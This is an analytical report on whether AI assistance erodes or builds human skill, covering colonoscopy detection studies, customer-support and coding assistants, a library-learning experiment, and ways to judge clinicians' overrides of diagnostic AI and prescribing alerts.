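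The researchers later described their study as hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters from other doctors. This seems right, because the fall in detection is too large to dismiss as chance, but so much else changed that we can't be confident AI caused it.

### A Norwegian trial before, during and after AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 procedures between November 2021 and June 2025.

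The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more. They used this measure instead of the ADR. Doctors estimated polyp size by eye, using an instrument for comparison, so the measure needed no laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
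| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

While the inexperienced doctors had AI, their odds of finding a polyp were 43 percent higher than before, after adjusting for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.11 to 1.84). The experienced doctors' polyp detection rate did not clearly change in any phase.

The inexperienced doctors showed no clear lasting gain or loss. Their unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase than in the first (36.3 percent compared with 31.9 percent), which suggests they kept part of their gain. But after the analysis accounted for which doctor did each procedure, the odds ratio between the two phases was 1.03 (interval 0.79 to 1.34).

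### The individual doctors behind the averages

The results for individual doctors show why the apparent gain disappeared. In this table, doctors A to G are inexperienced and H to M are experienced.

| Doctor | Before AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22 of 96 (22.9%) | 3 of 17 (17.6%) |
| B | 48 of 104 (46.2%) | 35 of 94 (37.2%) |
| C | 38 of 106 (35.8%) | 50 of 112 (44.6%) |
| D | 20 of 91 (22.0%) | 3 of 25 (12.0%) |
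| E | 30 of 98 (30.6%) | 25 of 82 (30.5%) |
| F | 26 of 71 (36.6%) | 53 of 132 (40.2%) |
| G | 32 of 112 (28.6%) | 4 of 14 (28.6%) |
| H | 78 of 216 (36.1%) | 74 of 260 (28.5%) |
| I | 31 of 83 (37.3%) | 41 of 107 (38.3%) |
| J | 11 of 95 (11.6%) | 11 of 117 (9.4%) |
| K | 93 of 325 (28.6%) | 64 of 255 (25.1%) |
| L | 13 of 91 (14.3%) | 13 of 47 (27.7%) |
| M | 78 of 265 (29.4%) | 81 of 259 (31.3%) |

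Doctors A, D and G had the lowest rates in the inexperienced group. They did 44 percent of the group's procedures in the first phase but only 12 percent in the last. If all seven doctors had kept their original rates, this change would have raised the group's average from 31.9 to 35.8 percent. A change in the mix of support tickets can shift an average in the same way.

Some of the individual results are misleading because the counts are small. Two or three more patients with a polyp would have erased the apparent fall of almost half in Doctor D's rate. Doctor G's rate looks unchanged, but one more patient with a polyp would have raised the later rate from 28.6 to 35.7 percent.

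The experienced group's average hardly changed, but doctor H's rate fell by almost eight points and doctor L's nearly doubled. A hospital that tracked only the average would miss both changes. However, they may not reflect changes in skill. In a standard statistical test, the 13 doctors' results varied between the two phases about as much as they would by chance.

Detecting a real change in one doctor takes a lot of data. By the sample-size formula given earlier for language models, detecting a fall in ADR from 30 to 24 percent requires about 670 procedures in each period. The Polish doctors averaged 42 unaided procedures each before AI was introduced and 34 after. Rajiv Bhuta, an American gastroenterologist quoted by The Hospitalist, said that his own ADR might vary by 8 percent or more by chance in such a small dataset. A clinic can therefore detect a moderate change across a team fairly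 quickly, but may need years of records to detect one in a single doctor.

### Whether the two studies conflict

One study found a loss of unaided skill and the other did not, but they measured different things.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced |
| What they had to find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
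| When researchers measured unaided skill again | While doctors still used AI on other days | After AI was removed |
| Unaided procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| Odds ratio for experienced doctors | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The use of different measures could explain part of the difference in results. If doctors who are used to AI miss more tiny adenomas but still find larger growths, the ADR would fall and the Norwegian measure would not. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation.

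Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may affect doctors' unaided work only while they are still using AI, and that the effect wears off after they stop. This would fit a change in habits, as Osmani suggests, better than a lasting loss of skill.

A Japanese study casts some doubt on this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, although AI remained in use in the other rooms. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

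In Norway, learning could also hide a loss of unaided skill. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and doctors at that stage would normally be improving. Between those phases, the share of their patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps, fell from 26 to 15 percent, and the patients' median age rose from 56 to 61. Both changes would tend to raise detection, and the odds ratio of 1.03 doesn't adjust for them.

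The Norwegian trial was larger but still could not rule out a meaningful loss. The lower end of its interval for experienced doctors corresponds to a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this wide between the two odds ratios about 7 percent of the time. The results are therefore in tension but don't contradict each other. Together they make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely than the Polish study alone suggested, but a smaller or temporary loss remains quite possible.

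### Comparison with doctors who never used AI

Both studies compared doctors with their own earlier performance. This removes fixed differences between doctors, but anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of AI. For example, if ADR had also fallen from 28 to 24 percent that winter at similar Polish centres without AI, only about two of the six points would be due to AI.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, build this comparison into their definition of a "skilling effect":

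skilling effect = unaided result after using AI until now − unaided result at the same time without ever having used AI

To estimate the skilling effect, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some doctors always to use AI and some never to use it. Others would start or stop at different times. The effect is the difference in detection between doctors who have just stopped using AI and those who never started, and it is negative if doctors have lost skill and positive if they have gained it. Because doctors stop after different lengths of use, the trial can also show whether a loss grows with exposure. Researchers could keep following these doctors to see whether their skill recovers.

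This design needs many doctors because its five time periods produce ten different schedules, each of which needs enough doctors for a reliable comparison. It also works only if one doctor's use of AI doesn't affect another's decisions. Colleagues in the same clinic may copy each other's habits, so it may be safer to randomise whole clinics, which requires even more doctors.

Many trials randomly assign AI case by case. The unaided cases then come from doctors who have been using AI on other cases, so the results don't show how those doctors would perform if they had never used it. Of 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

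Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this problem has made AI look better than it is in earlier colonoscopy trials. In their own data, AI seems to add about three points compared with unaided procedures in the same months, but to subtract about three compared with unaided procedures from before AI was in use.

Dominitz and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate hospitals as controls, comparing 42 randomly selected Veterans Health Administration facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. The ADR rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others, a difference of 4.9 points between the two changes. Loss of skill from AI use among the control doctors can't explain this gain, because their hospitals had not introduced AI. But the study did not measure unaided skill at the hospitals that received AI, so it doesn't show whether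 doctors there lost skill.

### Why automation makes rare skills more important

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this concern about factory control rooms and aircraft cockpits decades before AI-assisted colonoscopy. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so a once-expert operator may be a beginner again by then. Failures also tend to involve unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than before automation.

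People also retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

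Colonoscopy is a mild case of this problem. The doctor still controls the camera and watches the screen throughout, and the software only adds boxes to the image. The Polish doctors also did 47 percent of their procedures in the later period without AI, so they had plenty of practice working unaided. If AI did lower their detection rate, reduced attention seems a more likely cause than forgotten skill. Bainbridge's argument would apply more strongly to doctors who had used AI in every procedure for years, or who had never learned to work without it.

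### Scheduled unaided work

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to have them practise on a simulator. In medicine, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, similarly recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

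The same sessions can serve as both practice and measurement if the hospital chooses the days at random. If doctors could choose, they might keep AI for difficult patients, which would make their unaided skill look better than it is. Doctors will still know that the AI is off and may concentrate harder, so scheduled sessions could overstate how well they would cope if the AI suddenly failed.

No one knows how much unaided work doctors need to maintain the skill. Detection fell in Poland although doctors worked without AI almost half the time, but it did not fall in Japan, where the split was similar. A hospital that schedules unaided days should therefore treat the amount as a guess and adjust it if detection falls.

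If AI helps patients, those examined on unaided days lose that benefit. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the ADR from 36.7 to 44.7 percent, a gain of 8 points, compared with 4.9 in the American veterans' study. Based on these two gains, a team that did 670 unaided procedures to check for a six-point fall in its ADR would miss adenomas in about 33 to 54 patients whose adenomas it would have found with AI.

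How much this would harm them is uncertain. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review. The review also found that AI leads doctors to remove more harmless polyps. AI may add nothing in some hospitals. Zhou's unit at Stanford found no significant difference in a three-month trial and stopped using the software. The case for limiting unaided days is therefore stronger where a hospital's own data show that AI helps.

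Hospitals could also measure unaided skill while still giving patients the benefit of AI. A doctor could inspect each part of the bowel unaided while the software silently recorded its findings, then review those findings before moving on. The hospital would learn what the doctor missed. This would take longer, and doctors might inspect less carefully if they knew a second check was coming. Tests on recorded videos with known growths would avoid any risk to patients, but they can't measure how well a doctor moves the camera to expose hidden parts of the bowel.

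Unaided skill also matters when the AI is working, because the software doesn't help equally with every kind of growth. In the veterans' study, AI did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which can also become cancerous (GI & Hepatology News, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 2026). The ADR leaves these lesions out, so a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors still find them without help has to count them separately.

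## Customer support and coding: skill across a team

The colonoscopy studies included too few doctors to show whether AI affects strong and weak workers differently. Customer support is better suited to this question because companies employ thousands of people to do similar work and record every conversation.

### An AI assistant for support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large American company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. A typical chat took about 40 minutes.

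The company introduced an AI assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant used GPT-3, an OpenAI model several generations older than today's. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

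Agents had to attend a three-hour training session first, and only two people ran the sessions. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service. In an average team, the share of agents with the assistant rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent in January 2021. This staggered start let the researchers compare agents with and without it in the same month, using a model of this form:

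result = month effect + agent effect + tenure effect + β × (1 with the assistant, 0 without) + chance

The month effect covers events such as tax season, the agent effect covers lasting differences between people, and the tenure effect covers normal learning on the job. β is the estimated effect of the assistant after accounting for all three. Simply comparing agents with and without the assistant would have exaggerated its effect, because the 1,636 agents who got it were already faster. They resolved 2.0 chats an hour before getting it and 2.5 afterward, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7.

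| Measure | Average before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Chats resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Handling time per chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Customer rating | 80 | −0.1 (no meaningful change) |

The customer rating is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. The number of chats resolved per hour reflects both speed and quality, because it is roughly the number handled per hour times the share resolved (2.4 × 0.82 = 1.97). Some subcontractors did not record resolutions consistently, so this measure covers only part of the workforce.

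Managers chose who got the assistant first, and they may have favoured stronger agents. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date the assistant first reached each agent's team. The effects on speed were almost the same, and the gain in chats resolved per hour was larger.

### Effects by skill and tenure

The researchers ranked agents by speed, resolution rate and customer rating before the agents received the assistant. Agents in the lowest fifth resolved 36 percent more chats per hour with the assistant. Those in the top fifth showed no significant change in chats per hour, but their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly.

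The results by tenure were similar. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolved chats an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing and did slightly lower-quality work. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the AI's suggestions may distract the best agents, or tempt them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Regression to the mean could also narrow the gap between strong and weak agents. But the top third of agents also resolved more chats per hour, when regression to the mean alone would have lowered their rate. This is reassuring about productivity, but it doesn't rule out regression to the mean as a cause of the small quality losses among the best agents.

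### Newer evidence from support and coding

A larger experiment with a newer model found the same pattern. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report on a test at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which randomly gave an assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support agents for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The researchers ranked agents by their one-to-five customer ratings from the four weeks before the test.

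| Agents by earlier rating | Change in chat duration | Change in rating | Change in share of dissatisfied customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −5.7% | +0.81 | −21.5 points |
| Second fifth | No clear change | +0.19 | −5.1 points |
| Middle fifth | −2.3% | +0.08 | −2.1 points |
| Fourth fifth | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Top fifth | No clear change | −0.28 | +7.0 points |

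Customers of the weaker agents were happier but just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. For the top fifth of agents, repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. A company that tracked only average ratings would have seen a small improvement and missed the decline among its best agents.

Ni and colleagues think that decline happened because the assistant disrupted the way top agents handled several chats at once. When these agents used it, they replied more slowly and seemed to spend longer in other chats before returning, though the evidence for the longer absences is weak. Over-reliance doesn't seem to explain the decline, because the top agents used suggestions in only 18 percent of chats, compared with 39 percent for the lowest fifth.

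The estimated gain for the weakest agents looks too large. Their average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and the assistant's estimated effect accounts for all of that rise. Regression to the mean should have produced some of it even without the assistant. Comparing them with similar agents who lacked the assistant should remove this effect, but the close match between the estimate and the full rise suggests that some may remain. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so the top fifth were talented newcomers, not veterans.

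Newer staff also gained most in a year-long experiment with 138 support agents. AI suggestions shortened response times by 22 percent overall and by an estimated 70 percent for a brand-new agent, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*.

Results from programming are less consistent. The business school MIT Sloan reports that in field experiments at three companies, less experienced developers used a coding assistant more and gained more from it. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) studied public code from 2019 to 2024. They estimate that AI wrote 37 percent of newcomers' code and 27 percent of the most experienced developers' code, but only senior developers produced more as a result. They suggest that senior developers are quicker to spot the AI's mistakes.

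*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, could help reconcile such conflicts by pointing out that some studies measure how much code junior developers produce, others its quality, and others what the developers understand afterwards. Juniors could produce more code while learning less. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict here, because both studies counted code contributions.

The size of the gain also depends on which output is measured. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers through three generations of coding tools. Together, the tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, probably because people still had to review and finish the work. The increase in code changes was larger for less active developers.

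Newer tools may also attract different users. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when Microsoft introduced command-line coding agents in early 2026, senior engineers were more likely than juniors to try one of them. A team therefore can't rely on published averages to predict which of its members will benefit.

### Measuring adherence to suggestions

To see how much agents relied on the support assistant, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured adherence, the share of its suggestions that an agent adopted. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, and they excluded messages for which the assistant offered no suggestion.

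Average adherence was 38 percent, with the middle half of results between 23 and 50 percent. Productivity rose by about 10 percent among the fifth of agents who adhered least in their first month, and by nearly 25 percent among the fifth who adhered most. Following the suggestions may have caused the larger gain, but perhaps the suggestions were better suited to the agents who followed them.

Adherence also increased with time. Among the third of agents with the lowest initial adherence, it started below 20 percent and rose by more than half within five months. Agents with over a year's experience began at 30 percent and newer ones at 37 percent, but the two groups converged. Individual agents' adherence rose too, so the increase was not just the result of sceptics leaving.

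Growing trust could explain the rise in adherence, but the most skilled agents increased their adherence as fast as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. They may have been saving effort. A more favourable explanation is that agents learned to write like the assistant, since similar replies they type unprompted also count as adherence. The measure can't show whether an agent is learning from the tool or just relying on it.

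### What happened when the assistant failed

The researchers used technical failures to separate learning from reliance on the assistant, which sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions jumped from the usual 30 to 40 percent to almost 100 percent.

During outages, agents' chats were about 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had the assistant, which would not be expected if they had only relied on it. The gain was small when an outage came one month after an agent got the assistant and larger after three months. It was mostly among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, while those who had often ignored them showed no improvement.

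This is good evidence that some agents learned something, but the estimates are rough. With the assistant working, chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter than before, so taken literally, the figures would mean agents were faster without it. More likely, the estimate is noisy because there were few outages, or the outages coincided with easier questions. Some agents also kept receiving suggestions during outages, which would make unaided work look better than it was.

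During outages, the researchers could measure only the length of each chat, not whether the agent solved the problem. A short chat could mean a skilled answer or a hurried one. An outage of a few hours can't show whether agents would still remember what they had learned if they went months without the assistant. The researchers could also learn little about agents who had the assistant from their first day, because those agents had no earlier unaided work for comparison.

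A drop in output during an outage is just as hard to interpret, because people who depend on a tool may still have the skill to work without it. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI service failures, includes a study of programs that trade automatically on the Ethereum blockchain. During OpenAI outages, people released about a third fewer new programs, while existing ones kept trading as normal. Releases appeared to rebound afterwards, so the developers may have been able to work without AI but preferred to wait.

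An organisation that wants to learn from its own AI outages should log exactly who lost access and when, save the results of the chats they handled during the outage, and compare them with results from similar chats at similar hours. It also has to allow for experience, since most newcomers get faster every month with or without AI.

### Learning a programming library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, avoids many of these problems by using a planned test of whether people acquire a new skill when AI helps them with the work. This differs from the colonoscopy question of whether experts lose a skill they already have.

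The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. All had instructions and web search, and a random half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

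The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give it as 17 percent). A gap this large would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. Participants without AI had met more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own.

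The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, according to Anthropic's summary, and the difference could be chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
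|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

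People who used AI to understand the Trio library scored far higher on the quiz than those who handed over the work. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so someone curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have done well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and participants had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that required it.

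Other experiments suggest that how people use AI matters. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a study of 1,222 people, those who lost access to AI did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. By contrast, participants in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) did no worse than a control group after losing access to AI, and the less educated kept part of their gain.

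*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. In another trial, people who practised empathic conversation themselves, with AI only giving feedback, improved substantially. The support assistant falls between these two cases, since agents still ran the conversation and saw how customers reacted to each reply. That may be why some of them learned from it.

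### A team whose results converge while its skills diverge

Everyday results can hide a loss of skill in part of a team. Suppose ten support agents take a test when their team starts using an AI assistant and another a year later. In each test, every agent handles 50 customer problems with the assistant and 50 equally hard ones without it, and the scores are the percentages solved. Agents A to E are experienced at the start, and F to J have just joined.

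| Agent | Assisted, at start | Assisted, a year later | Unaided, at start | Unaided, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 86 | 86 |
| C | 88 | 90 | 82 | 82 |
| D | 86 | 88 | 80 | 78 |
| E | 84 | 88 | 76 | 74 |
| F | 82 | 88 | 72 | 74 |
| G | 80 | 88 | 70 | 64 |
| H | 78 | 88 | 66 | 56 |
| I | 76 | 86 | 64 | 52 |
| J | 74 | 86 | 62 | 46 |

The agents now perform almost equally well with the assistant but differ more than before without it. Four statistics summarise the change, taking 60 percent as the minimum for working alone.

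| Statistic | Assisted, at start | Assisted, a year later | Unaided, at start | Unaided, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 83 | 88 | 74 | 74 |
| Lowest tenth (here one person) | 74 | 86 | 62 | 46 |
| Average of A–E minus average of F–J | 10 | 2 | 16 | 24 |
| Number scoring at least 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

All the assisted figures look healthy, and the median unaided score hasn't changed. The drift appears only in the other three unaided statistics. The number of people who can work alone is probably the most useful for planning. If the company needs eight people to keep the service running during an outage, this team is now one person short.

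The gap by tenure shows whether newcomers are learning. New staff normally improve, so their own first scores are too low a baseline. At the company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, agents without the assistant went from about 1.8 to 2.5 resolved chats an hour in their first eight to ten months. A better baseline is how earlier recruits performed at the same tenure, before the assistant was introduced. By that measure, even agent F, who gained two points, may have learned less than usual.

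Assisted scores are a poor substitute for an unaided test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which predictions based on people's assisted performance overestimated how well they would do alone. Live results can also mislead. Alibaba's software assigned customers to agents partly by their past performance, so the agents did not all face the same work.

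As in colonoscopy, individual scores are noisy. With 50 problems, J's score of 46 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the team should retest J with new problems before drawing conclusions. In a larger team, the lowest tenth includes several people, so its score is more stable.

People also have to take the test without AI, which is hard to ensure. In the Trio experiment's two pilot studies, 35 percent of participants in one and 25 percent in the other used AI when they were not supposed to. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

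Others may refuse to take part. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which developers did some of their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it, and a growing share of developers did not want to join at all. If the people who rely on AI most avoid an unaided test, the team will look more skilled than it is. This is another reason to collect the baseline early and test everyone, or a random sample, instead of volunteers.

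### When people join and leave

A team's skill distribution can change even if nobody's skill does. Suppose A and B leave soon after the first test, and two recruits who score 58 and 56 unaided replace them. The median falls from 74 to 68, and the number able to work alone falls from ten to eight. A manager might blame the assistant, even though every remaining agent is as skilled as before.

Departures can also hide a real decline. If every agent instead loses four points and the two weakest, I and J, leave without being replaced, the median is still 74.

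A simple calculation separates these effects on the team's average:

change in team average = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − T₀) + (T₁ − S₁)

T₀ and T₁ are the whole team's average scores on the first and second tests. S₀ and S₁ are the average scores of the people who were on the team for both tests. The three terms give the change in skill among those who stayed, the effect of departures and the effect of hiring.

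| | A and B leave, two recruits join | Everyone loses four points, I and J leave |
|---|---|---|
| Change among those who stayed | 0 | −4 |
| Effect of departures | −3.3 | +2.95 |
| Effect of hiring | −2.9 | 0 |
| Change in team average | −6.2 | −1.05 |

The first team needs to train its recruits or keep its experts, while the second needs to find out why everyone is getting worse. As with a change in the mix of tickets, the first team's loss still affects customers, who now get less skilled agents during an outage.

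The calculation works only if enough people take both tests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 60 percent of contact centre agents leave each year. At that rate, a team of ten might have only four people with scores from both tests. Those four may also be unusual, since struggling agents could be more likely to leave. More frequent tests would reach more people before they leave, and testing recruits before they first use the assistant would give each an unaided baseline.

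The assistant may affect which agents stay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents with less than six months' experience were about 10 percentage points less likely to leave if they had the assistant, compared with a usual rate of 25 percent. They caution that managers may have given it to people they expected to stay. But if the assistant does keep more newcomers in the job, the team's average unaided skill could fall at first because more beginners remain, and later rise as they gain experience.

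## Judging overrides in prescribing, bail and child welfare

A team can keep all its skill and still stop correcting the AI. Many organisations watch for this by counting overrides, which software can log automatically. But two reviewers can have the same override rate and review very differently, as the earlier example of reviewers A and B showed. Researchers in hospitals, courts and child welfare have found three ways to tell good overrides from bad ones.

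### One override rate, several explanations

Reviewers override some wrong outputs and some right ones, and the override rate is the sum of the two:

override rate = e · c + (1 − e) · f

Suppose the AI's error rate (e) is 10 percent, and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors (c) and override 5 percent of its correct outputs (f). The override rate is then 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 12.5 percent.

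A year later the rate is 8.5 percent. The table shows three changes that could each explain the fall.

| | At the baseline | The AI makes fewer errors | Reviewers catch fewer errors | Reviewers override fewer right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 10% | 4.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Right outputs overridden | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Override rate | 12.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
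| Missed errors per 1,000 outputs | 20 | 9 | 60 | 20 |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 64% | 44% | 47% | 94% |
| Errors among accepted outputs | 2.3% | 1.0% | 6.6% | 2.2% |

If the AI has improved, missed errors have halved. If the reviewers have become less careful, missed errors have tripled.

Checking the overrides would not settle whether the AI had improved or the reviewers had become careless. About 44 percent of overrides are justified in one case and 47 percent in the other, and detecting that difference would take thousands of overrides. Checking accepted outputs is much more informative. In a random sample of 200, a checker would expect to find about two errors if the AI had improved and 13 if the reviewers had become careless. Planting errors would directly measure the share that reviewers catch.

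### Rejected advice about ear disease

When an AI system is accurate, many overrides will be mistakes. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 doctors at a South Korean hospital to diagnose 100 images of eardrums. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images while seeing an AI's diagnosis of each one. The AI got the main diagnosis right in 95 of the 100 images.

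In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. On the second reading, the doctors adopted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33.

At least 55 of the doctors' 104 rejections were of a correct AI diagnosis. The AI was wrong on five images, which makes 65 readings across the 13 doctors. In 16 of those, the doctor first disagreed with the AI and then adopted its mistake, so at most 49 of the rejections were of a wrong diagnosis.

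| Doctors | Disagreements with the AI | AI's diagnosis rejected | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| 5 senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| 5 junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Senior and junior residents rejected the AI's advice at similar rates, but the seniors were right almost three times as often when they did. Professors rejected it about twice as often as the senior residents and were right at a similar rate when they did. A hospital that logged only rejections, and not whether they were correct, would have grouped the senior and junior residents together and singled out the professors.

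Some of the rejections may have come from inconsistency rather than considered disagreement. In a further 33 readings, not included in the 104, a doctor had agreed with the AI's correct diagnosis the first time but gave a wrong one three months later, with the AI's answer on the screen.

The test also favoured the AI. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two specialists had agreed, which removed the ambiguous ones where a doctor might have had better reason to overrule the AI. The doctors saw a single still image and took a median of three seconds, so they had little information that the AI lacked.

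### Prescribing: experts review the charts

In everyday practice, there is often no known right answer against which to judge an override. Hospitals have faced this problem for decades with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsafe doses. Much of this software follows fixed rules and is far simpler than current AI, but researchers have studied overrides of its alerts closely because doctors have overridden so many.

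Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. To judge the overrides, the researchers typically agreed on criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then read the patient's chart and the prescriber's stated reason. For example, they might accept an override of an interaction alert if the patient had already taken both drugs safely.

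The results vary greatly by type of alert. The middle columns of this table come from an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, and the last column gives the range across the studies in the review.

| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An allergy | 77% | 92% | 83–100% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 12–88% |
| An interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 0–84% |
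| A duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 82–98% |
| The patient's age | 79% | 39% | 14–57% |
| A drug outside the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 57–83% |

(The ranges follow the results that the review lists for each study. Its abstract gives different limits for allergy, kidney and interaction alerts.)

The doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often. But they wrongly overrode about six of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A hospital that used the override rate to decide which alerts needed attention would have treated the two alike.

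A high override rate can also be a reasonable response to poor alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes a review of 382 alerts, of which only 28 (7 percent) were clinically relevant. The researchers picked alerts for the 20 drugs whose warnings doctors overrode most, so this share is probably lower than for alerts in general. They also included 182 alerts that doctors had not overridden. This is better than checking overrides alone, because it can also reveal bad advice that doctors followed.

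Clinicians who often override alerts may still usually be right to do so. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode the most drug interaction alerts. They judged 68 percent of the overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks that included heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

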